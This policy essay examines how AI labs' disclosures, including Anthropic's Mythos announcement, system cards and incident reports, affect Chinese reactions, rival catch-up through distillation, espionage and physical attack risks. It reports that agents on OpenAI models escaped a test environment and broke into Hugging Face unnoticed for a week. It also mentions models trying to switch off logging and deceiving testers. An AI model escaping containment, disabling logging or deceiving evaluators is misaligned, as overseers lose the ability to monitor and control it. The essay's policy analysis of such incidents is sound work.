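Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers use, to take complete control of a machine.

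The makers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many of the flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it show later what it had known in April.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

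A Chinese official who feared an attack would have found some comfort in the defensive purpose but little in the rest. Anthropic listed China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. It also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. An official who feared falling behind would have learned that the lead was large and that Anthropic wanted to preserve it.

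### The Chinese response from April to September

The first reactions were fairly calm. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary, found few Chinese observers who openly doubted Anthropic's claims, and some who sympathised. One writer for the technology site GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. An anonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own defences first. Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, worried that if the best models were no longer on sale, weaker laboratories could not copy them or even learn how they worked.

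Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more worried. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies rely on much of the same software as everyone else. The analysts argued that Anthropic's partners could find and fix flaws in it early, while Chinese firms would have to search alone and stay exposed for longer. This complaint is partly overstated, because Chinese users of Linux can install the same fixes as anyone else. It is stronger for software made in China, which Anthropic's partners have little reason to check.

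China also seems to have asked for access to the model. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* retells a New York Times report from May about a closed meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted in Singapore in April. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access, and they refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and news of it alarmed the National Security Council.

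Chow noted that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. During the same visit, Anthropic published a paper calling for tighter limits on China's access to chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.

On 4 June, Li Yan, who directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, accused Anthropic in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) of creating an "exclusive AI club" that shut out most countries. He called the episode an escalation of technological containment and concluded that China needed advanced AI that it controlled itself. The essay appeared in English on a site about US-China relations, so he was probably also trying to influence foreign readers.

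The American government then made the exclusion official on 12 June, when it imposed export controls barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic believed the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Two weeks later the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

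By August the worry had reached Chinese officials, who feared an offensive weapon, according to two outlets' summaries of the Bloomberg report. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that officials were drafting possible countermeasures, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones first. The Standard added that they had no immediate plans to use these measures and wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

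On 30 August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian set a condition for the talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The United States would first have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account also wanted the participants to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition.

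The talks went ahead in September without any public sign that Washington had met this condition. The United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Afterwards, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on setting up the incident channel, which the two leaders approved later that week.

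### Existence, description and exclusion

Chinese alarm could have come from Mythos's existence, Anthropic's description of it, or China's lack of access to it. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and only the description is a matter of disclosure policy.

The evidence is strongest for exclusion. The IDC analysts, Li and the officials in the Bloomberg report all complained of it, and the request in Singapore was an attempt to end it. But a request for access doesn't prove fear, since a Chinese laboratory would also have liked to study or copy the model. Exclusion is also easy to complain about in public, because a government can call it unfair without admitting that its own networks are vulnerable.

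The model's existence explains the fear of attack, and officials had more evidence than Anthropic's own statements. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 5 June that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, to help it use Mythos and design offensive operations. Three days earlier, Anthropic had widened access to about 150 organisations, including NATO. A Chinese planner who read both reports had good reason for concern, whatever the April announcement contained.

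There is less evidence that the description itself did the harm. None of these critics asked Anthropic to publish less, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted stricter disclosure rules. The description did reveal to everyone at once how strong the model was, and it came with the remark about a decisive lead. Anthropic could have left out that remark without weakening its warning about software flaws.

The causes also reinforce each other, because a powerful hacking model is more frightening to a government that is shut out of it. Nobody can tell from a few articles and anonymous accounts how much each cause contributed to the alarm. There is no measure of what Chinese officials feared before 7 April, and much else happened in the same months, including threats of American sanctions over copied models, a new American blacklisting of Chinese firms and bargaining before a summit.

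The evidence doesn't test the race models directly either, because they predict how many precautions a developer takes and none of these reports shows whether Chinese laboratories took fewer. Li's essay does raise a doubt about one prediction of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, that a state competes less when it learns it is far behind. Li looked at a large gap and concluded that China should work harder to close it. The model can't represent that response because it fixes each state's capability at the start.

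### If Anthropic had said nothing

The model's abilities would probably not have stayed secret for long. Documents about it had leaked about two weeks before the announcement, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026). More than 50 organisations were going to use it, and a sudden run of fixes to old flaws in well-known software would have attracted attention. Others also disclosed what it could do. On 13 May The Information reported that British government researchers had found that a newer version could carry out attacks that the earlier one could not. In June an American official said Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

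Without the announcement, Beijing would most likely have learned the main facts within weeks or months, from leaks or spies. It would have known that an American company had secretly built a powerful hacking tool and shared it with selected American firms. That seems more alarming than the announcement, though this is a guess. Silence would have delayed this discovery, which could have mattered if Chinese laboratories took the announcement as a sign of where to invest.

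Anthropic had better options than silence. It could have described the same flaws, dropped the call for a decisive lead, and offered to report flaws in Chinese software to the companies that make it. This would have answered part of IDC's complaint without giving anyone in China the model, though no company can remove the fear of attack.

### AlphaGo and Anthropic's figures on its own research

An older case comes closer to isolating the effect of a demonstration. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind had already published its method, and a program that plays a board game is not a threat to anyone. Even so, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, describes how Chinese military writers took the victory as evidence that AI could help commanders plan and make decisions in war. They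 were also studying the Pentagon's plans for AI at the time, so AlphaGo was not the only reason for their interest. But the case shows that a display of capability can interest a rival's armed forces without hostile words or a weapon.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai responded quite differently to a June 2026 disclosure from Anthropic. The company had warned that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years and called for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause. To support the warning, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from single digits before early 2025. Its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

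Fudan University's researchers read these figures largely as a show of strength for investors, though a government afraid of a runaway lead might have found them terrifying. They pointed out that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before publishing the warning and released two new models five days after it. They also quoted Western critics who thought the company was exaggerating how close self-improving AI was.

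In the race models, every team believes what it learns. The Fudan researchers suspected Anthropic's reasons for publishing its numbers, though they didn't accuse it of inventing them, and a reader with that suspicion may be neither calmed nor alarmed. In the same disclosure, Anthropic cited METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability doubles about every four months, which deserves more attention from anyone using those models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager would expect such regular progress in a decisive race, where two rivals who discover that they are nearly level have the most reason to cut corners.

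## How much published information helps a rival catch up

One rival can nearly catch up with another by learning from it. Published documents are one way to learn, but a rival's use of a document doesn't show how much the publisher lost. If the rival reads in January what it would have worked out itself by March, it has gained two months. If a spy had already delivered the information, or anyone could get it by buying an account, the rival may have gained nothing.

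### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department released an official account of how the country had built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it. Princeton University Press published the account as a book that September, and it immediately became a bestseller, as Graham (2025) recounts in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

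In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth addressed the book to engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, since citizens bore the final responsibility for the nation's policy. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to settle what its thousands of scientists could say when they faced questions. They could discuss anything in the report, and in his foreword he threatened anyone who disclosed more with the Espionage Act. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces a diary passage in which the writer, apparently Secretary of War Henry Stimson, describes the aim as countering "reckless statements" by independent scientists. Stimson and his advisers would have preferred to publish nothing if they could have prevented such statements, but the harm from publishing the report looked fairly small compared with the harm from a stream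 of uncontrolled leaks.

Smyth and the project's censors agreed on a rule for what could go in. A fact had to help readers understand the project, or be likely to help American scientists in their work. It also had to meet at least one of four further conditions:

- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could deduce it from existing knowledge and the news that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
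- 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

This is close to asking what a rival would soon have had anyway, and the condition about deduction even allows for what a rival learns from knowing that something can be done. An account published by the IAEA calls the bombing of Hiroshima "the great disclosure". Once everyone knew that a bomb could work, any major industrial country with good scientists and engineers could eventually make one.

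Under this rule, Smyth included the nuclear physics but left out the bomb's design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. But the rule applied to facts one at a time, so a reader of the whole book could still learn which methods of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, thought this invaluable to any country starting out, because nothing helps a large research effort more than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought publication wise on balance, for much the same reason as Stimson. In 1947, however, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission called publication a serious breach of security.

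Outsiders could also fill in some of what Smyth had omitted. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar and sonar during the war, but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind his report. They submitted a book manuscript in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948. They also agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives, which was then among the project's most sensitive secrets.

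One late cut drew Soviet attention to the problem it was meant to hide. The August edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, a problem that another country might discover only after building its own reactor. The Princeton edition omitted the sentence. The Soviet translators worked mainly from that edition, but their version included the missing sentence, so they had evidently compared the two.

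The Soviet translation of the Smyth Report was typeset by mid-November 1945, and a state publisher printed about 30,000 copies in January. By then Soviet intelligence had better material on the bomb itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb in detail, including the parts Smyth left out. But Soviet security restricted the stolen papers to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and a small circle around him. The report could go to thousands of engineers who would never see those papers, and Soviet scientists consulted it when they ran into obstacles.

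The book's separate contribution is hard to measure because the Soviet project was using both it and espionage. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. It tested its first in August 1949, so espionage and the book together probably saved a few years at most. Neither could fix the uranium shortage that also held the project back. Anyone applying Groves's rule has to estimate how capable the rival is, and Groves himself badly underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to need as long as 20 years.

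### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had taught o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also reported that o1's scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

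OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. It also hid the raw reasoning, showing users only a summary, apart from a few complete examples in the announcement. The reasons it gave included competitive advantage, users' experience and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. The full version, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it. According to the paper, the company started from V3, its general-purpose model, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. It rewarded correct answers and let the model work out how to reach them. This reinforcement learning alone raised the score on AIME from about 16% to more than 70%, but the reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this,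 DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning, and then on a much larger set of solutions that its own models had written. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about level with o1.

The existence proof can explain part of this speed. It can't have supplied the algorithm, because in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the one it used. Ten weeks is so short that DeepSeek had probably begun work before OpenAI's announcement. But o1 showed that the approach was worth a very large investment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since o1 appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason in this way. Alibaba and Moonshot AI also released reasoning models within about four months of o1, which suggests that a strong laboratory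 could make a lot of progress from the news that the approach worked.

The competing explanation is distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Mahmood told the House of Representatives' committee on China that R1 was the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack, and pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that DeepSeek had been copying American models since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1.

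This evidence is weaker for R1 itself than it looks. The advisory names twelve American models as DeepSeek's sources, but most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, and o1 is not on the list. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 in mind. DeepSeek told the journal *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though V3 had learned from web pages that could include text those models had written. OpenAI also hid almost all of o1's reasoning, which would have made it difficult for DeepSeek to copy. DeepSeek quite possibly did some distillation from other models, but distillation need not be the main explanation for R1.

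The R1 paper shows how much more rivals can learn from a published method than from a score. After o1's announcement, outsiders spent months guessing how it worked, and many suspected that it searched through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek reported in the paper that it had tried this and failed, which spared other laboratories from testing it themselves. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Solving a number puzzle is far simpler than what frontier models do. The paper was also available to any American company that wanted to learn from it.

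### Four ways for capability to spread

Published documents are only one of a rival's sources. It can also use the model and train its own on the outputs, hire people who built the model, or steal files.

American companies complain most about distillation. OpenAI told the House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise its requests, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation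 campaign against Claude* (2026).

The September figures were much larger. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them from Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that Alibaba's campaign targeted the written reasoning of two Claude Opus models. The June and September counts may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

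An experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper gives some idea of how much such exchanges help. DeepSeek trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. The same smaller model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Copying a stronger model therefore worked better, and it took far fewer examples than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. However, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, gives Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek as only about 150,000 exchanges. Raw counts are a rough guide, because one exchange may be a single line and another a long coding session.

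The claims about distillation also come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. The three agencies argue that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, but they infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort more than of results. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much of China's AI sector depends on the practice. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations reflect American anxiety about losing dominance. Distillation is a standard technique, as Anthropic and SCSP both accept; they object to the fake accounts and the breach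 of access rules.

Distillation may also make a rival look closer to catching up than it is. ASIS describes an April 2026 memo in which the White House official Michael Kratsios warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks. If he is right, distillation narrows the gap in test scores faster than the gap in usefulness.

The evidence on people who change jobs is mostly career histories. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Hiring from American companies can't account for most of DeepSeek's skill, but one well-placed person may know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish that. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI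 researcher, its chief AI scientist.

Theft is the hardest route to measure because the victim may never notice it. Court cases show only the minimum amount of theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he had secret ties to Chinese firms. Break-ins by outside hackers add to the total.

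| Route | What the rival gets | Recent evidence | Would a vaguer system card stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Existence proofs, sometimes know-how | A Chinese preview ten weeks after o1; a small copy of R1's method within days | Partly |
| Access and distillation | The model's answers, sometimes its reasoning | Nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude | No |
| Job moves | Know-how, including what failed | About a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had spent time in the United States | No |
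| Theft | Anything, including model weights | Thousands of pages in the Ding case | No, though the thief might find it harder to choose a target |

These figures don't share a unit, so they can't be used to rank the routes. They do show that three of the routes would stay open even if a company stopped publishing system cards. The three main recommendations in the agencies' advisory are to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share intelligence between companies. None of them involves publishing less.

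### Estimates of the gap

By most estimates, the lead that secrecy might protect is a matter of months. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months.

CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

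p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times higher. On a question that DeepSeek's model gets right half the time, GPT-5.5 should be right about 93% of the time. The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On one mathematics contest, the two models scored 97% and 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, which no developer could have trained on, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance.

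Epoch AI arrives at a similar figure by a different method. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap on its index has been unsteady. SCSP reads Epoch AI's chart as showing about 26 points in September 2023, 3 when R1 came out and 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap equals a little over four months.

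In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that converting a gap in points into months requires some judgement. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, a new one scores 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in December. The Chinese company is 11 months behind if measured from the January model and five months behind if measured from the July model. A straight line between the two American models reaches 155 in April, which gives a lag of eight months. All three answers are defensible, though the last is probably the best.

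Some measures make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance. In October, a new Moonshot model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. But an index can hide a large difference in one skill. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) measures, among other things, whether a model can turn a known flaw into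 a working attack.

Most of these figures compare released models. A stronger unreleased model at an American company would make the American lead longer than they show, and one at a Chinese company would make it shorter.

### What a short gap implies for secrecy

A seven-month gap can support opposite conclusions. One is that secrecy achieves little. If Chinese laboratories can match most American results within seven months, a withheld fact loses its value in about that time. Meanwhile, the public, outside researchers and friendly governments go without it. R1 supports this conclusion, because DeepSeek already had an algorithm and the people to use it.

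The other conclusion is that each month of the lead has become more valuable. A method that saves a rival two months removes a twelfth of a two-year lead but a quarter of an eight-month one. The leader may also have planned to spend those months on safety tests. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals cut their precautions, so the damage goes beyond the lost months.

The disagreement is partly about why the gap is short. If Chinese companies are close because they copy, stopping the copying would lengthen the American lead, but secrecy won't push them back if they are close because they do good research. SCSP, which favours stronger protection, concedes that test scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, and credits Chinese engineers with real advances. The hacking results hint at copying. American companies guard hacking ability more tightly than most other skills,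 and Kimi K3 was far behind in it, as one would expect if access to American models had been helping Chinese companies with other skills. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking, and the agencies allege that it took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, so data evidently got out despite tight controls.

Even if copying explains much of why the gap is so short, that is a better reason to guard accounts, and to hide raw reasoning as OpenAI did, than to cut system cards. Secrecy in documents is most justified for methods that a rival can't infer from using the product.

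### Which parts of a system card save a rival time

With a small change, Groves's question about the college laboratory also works for system cards. A developer can ask whether a strong rival laboratory would learn a given fact anyway, well before the developer's lead runs out.

Publishing scores for a model already on public sale almost never helps a rival much, because the rival can buy access, or use someone else's account, and run its own tests within days. According to SCSP, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Scores that continue a familiar trend also save a rival little time, even for an unreleased model, because rivals were expecting them. A surprising score for an unreleased model can persuade a rival to put money into an approach it had neglected, which might save it months. OpenAI's o1 probably persuaded rivals in this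 way.

Reports of how a model behaves give a rival almost no help in catching up. A rival that reads about a model's three attempts to switch off logging, or about how often a model deceives its testers, is no closer to building that model. It may learn to look for the same fault in its own systems, which would be good for everyone.

A rival learns most from passages that connect a gain to its cause. The sentence in the invented system card about training on self-written tasks gives no code or data, but a rival could learn from it which of a dozen plausible experiments to run first. Smyth's readers got the same kind of help when they learned which ways of making bomb material had worked. Reports of failed experiments also help a rival, as do charts of how much performance improves with each extra unit of computing, which it can use to set its budget.

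Test materials need more care than they usually get. Describing 20 network intrusion exercises doesn't harm the developer's lead, but the full exercises, with a program that scores them automatically, are similar to the computer-checkable problems DeepSeek used to train R1. The risk of publishing samples of raw reasoning also depends on how many are released. A handful lets outsiders judge whether the model reasons honestly, but a rival could use a few hundred thousand to train its own model.

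A developer should settle these questions before publishing the first version, because companies sometimes revise their system cards and anyone who saved the original can compare the two. Deleting a training detail a month later protects very little and shows careful readers which sentence mattered. Soviet translators noticed a deletion of this kind about the Hanford reactors.

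## What disclosures reveal to spies and attackers

A government can steal a finished model, or wreck the data centre where a rival is training one, without learning how to build a model itself. A thief wants to know which company has the best model and how well it guards the files, while an attacker wants to know where the computers are and what would disable them.

### Statements about security

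RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should keep out. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story of 5 December 2026, reports that two people told the Financial Times the leading American laboratories were at or just below level 3, though Reuters could not confirm this. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a laboratory at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. The top level should withstand an operation by a leading state lasting years and costing up to $1 billion.

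A foreign intelligence service would learn from this that an attempt to steal the model weights has a fair chance of working, though it probably thought so already. Anthropic said openly that the security standard it adopted for its strongest models in 2025 did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically. A year earlier, in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had complained that the laboratories measured their security against "random tech startups".

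A timetable or a comparison between companies would help a spy more. If a company announces that it will reach level 4 next June, an intelligence service that was planning a theft for the autumn has a reason to hurry. A service choosing among several companies will look first at the one with the weakest defences, but if all of them publish the same level, the figure doesn't help it choose. A company could avoid both problems by stating publicly which kinds of attacker it can stop today, and giving its regulator the timetable and the list of gaps.

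It would be a mistake to go further and hide the level altogether, because legislators and customers need to know that the companies can't yet keep out a determined state, and such states can find this out by trying to break in. Meeting a given level may also provide less protection than it used to. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports a change that would undermine the distinction between criminals and governments that level 3 depends on.

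### Incident reports

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. Its technical report attributed much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model" and described how the company was strengthening the security of its research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had not known about the breach until a week after it happened.

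A spy could infer from these statements that OpenAI had something worth stealing that nobody could buy, and that an intruder in its research network might have had several days before anyone noticed. The plans also gave some idea of which defences would soon be harder to get past.

The value of the first inference depends on the spy service's budget. Suppose a service can afford one serious operation against four laboratories, and thinks each is equally likely to hold the strongest hidden model. It will choose correctly a quarter of the time. With an incident report that identifies the laboratory, it will choose correctly nearly every time, about a fourfold improvement. A service that can afford all four operations would find the model without the report.

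China may well be in the second position. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting a national AI effort from espionage and sabotage, says China has almost certainly penetrated the frontier laboratories already. Readers of the redacted public version can't fully check that judgement. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports a milder view from former officials, who told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

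Despite these risks, OpenAI's report gave foreign governments useful information about loss of control, including what the agents did, how long the company took to find out and what it changed. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis of the main week. OpenAI could have attributed the trouble to "one of our models" without disclosing the unreleased one. But then readers would not have known that most of the trouble came from a system that nobody outside the company could test, which is an important part of the warning. OpenAI had a stronger reason to omit the unfinished security work, since a regulator could have checked on it in private.

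OpenAI took the opposite approach with an earlier incident. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. According to CryptoSlate, the hacker took details of the company's AI designs but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident* recounts that executives told the staff that April but kept it from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI.

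By keeping the break-in secret, the company avoided encouraging other thieves. But it also kept counter-intelligence officers from testing the executives' belief that no foreign government was involved, which a company is badly placed to judge by itself. This is a good argument for reporting break-ins to the government in confidence, but a weaker one for publishing them immediately.

Voluntary disclosure also exposes the developers that disclose more than those that stay silent. KQED noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their systems had escaped containment, and that no law in force required public disclosure. Their competitors may have had similar failures. A casual reader will think the two companies that disclosed are the careless ones, and a spy gets clues only about those two. If every developer had to publish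 on the same terms, an incident report would do less to single out the developer that published it.

### What attackers find without help

Later the same month, three security researchers from a small firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude models. The work was authorised under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The researchers reached OpenAI's main internal store of code less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They made one harmless change request to prove they had access, then stopped.

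*三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), quotes a description of OpenAI's internal code repository as a vault for the company's secret recipes, though the repository doesn't hold model weights. Plumb reports that the researchers did not read the source code, but OpenAI's own review found that they read a limited amount of code and information about it. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

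Nothing in a system card or a risk report would have helped the researchers much. One flaw was in another company's software and the other was in OpenAI's own systems, and the researchers found both by looking for them. Hacktron published its account on 17 September, almost two months after the companies had fixed the flaws, so readers learned that OpenAI had been vulnerable but could not use the flaws to break in. OpenAI's response went well beyond the bounty. Its president, Greg Brockman, disclosed that the company had at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they found and repaired some serious problems.

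CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* treated the hack as a sign of how vulnerable frontier laboratories are. That seems fair, since a state service should be able to get further than three people with ordinary subscriptions. But the researchers were looking for any way in, whereas a spy wants a particular file and has to avoid being noticed.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes outsiders who got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third party, with the help of knowledge from an earlier data breach. Anthropic's announcement in April had made it publicly known that the model was worth reaching, but did not include how to reach it.

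Documented theft by a state is harder to find. The clearest public case is still that of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, who took documents rather than a model. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike judged in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year. China has denied such accusations in the past. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the shortage of proven cases is poor evidence that theft is rare.

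The Jerusalem Post's story also cited a New York Times report that hackers tied to China had used an AI tool to breach sensitive CIA and FBI networks. If American officials are right, the breach strengthens the case for giving regulators only summaries, as California does, because a small state agency is unlikely to protect its files better than the CIA does.

### What anyone can see of a data centre

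For an attacker, the important facts are physical, and most of them are the same facts that an inspector would need.

| Fact about a site | Use to an inspector | Use to an attacker | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where to point satellites or send a team | Where to aim | Yes, if the site is very large |
| Size and cooling | An upper limit on how much computing happens there | Which sites matter most | Roughly |
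| Power supply | Whether the site is running, and how hard | A way to stop the computers without touching the building | Partly |
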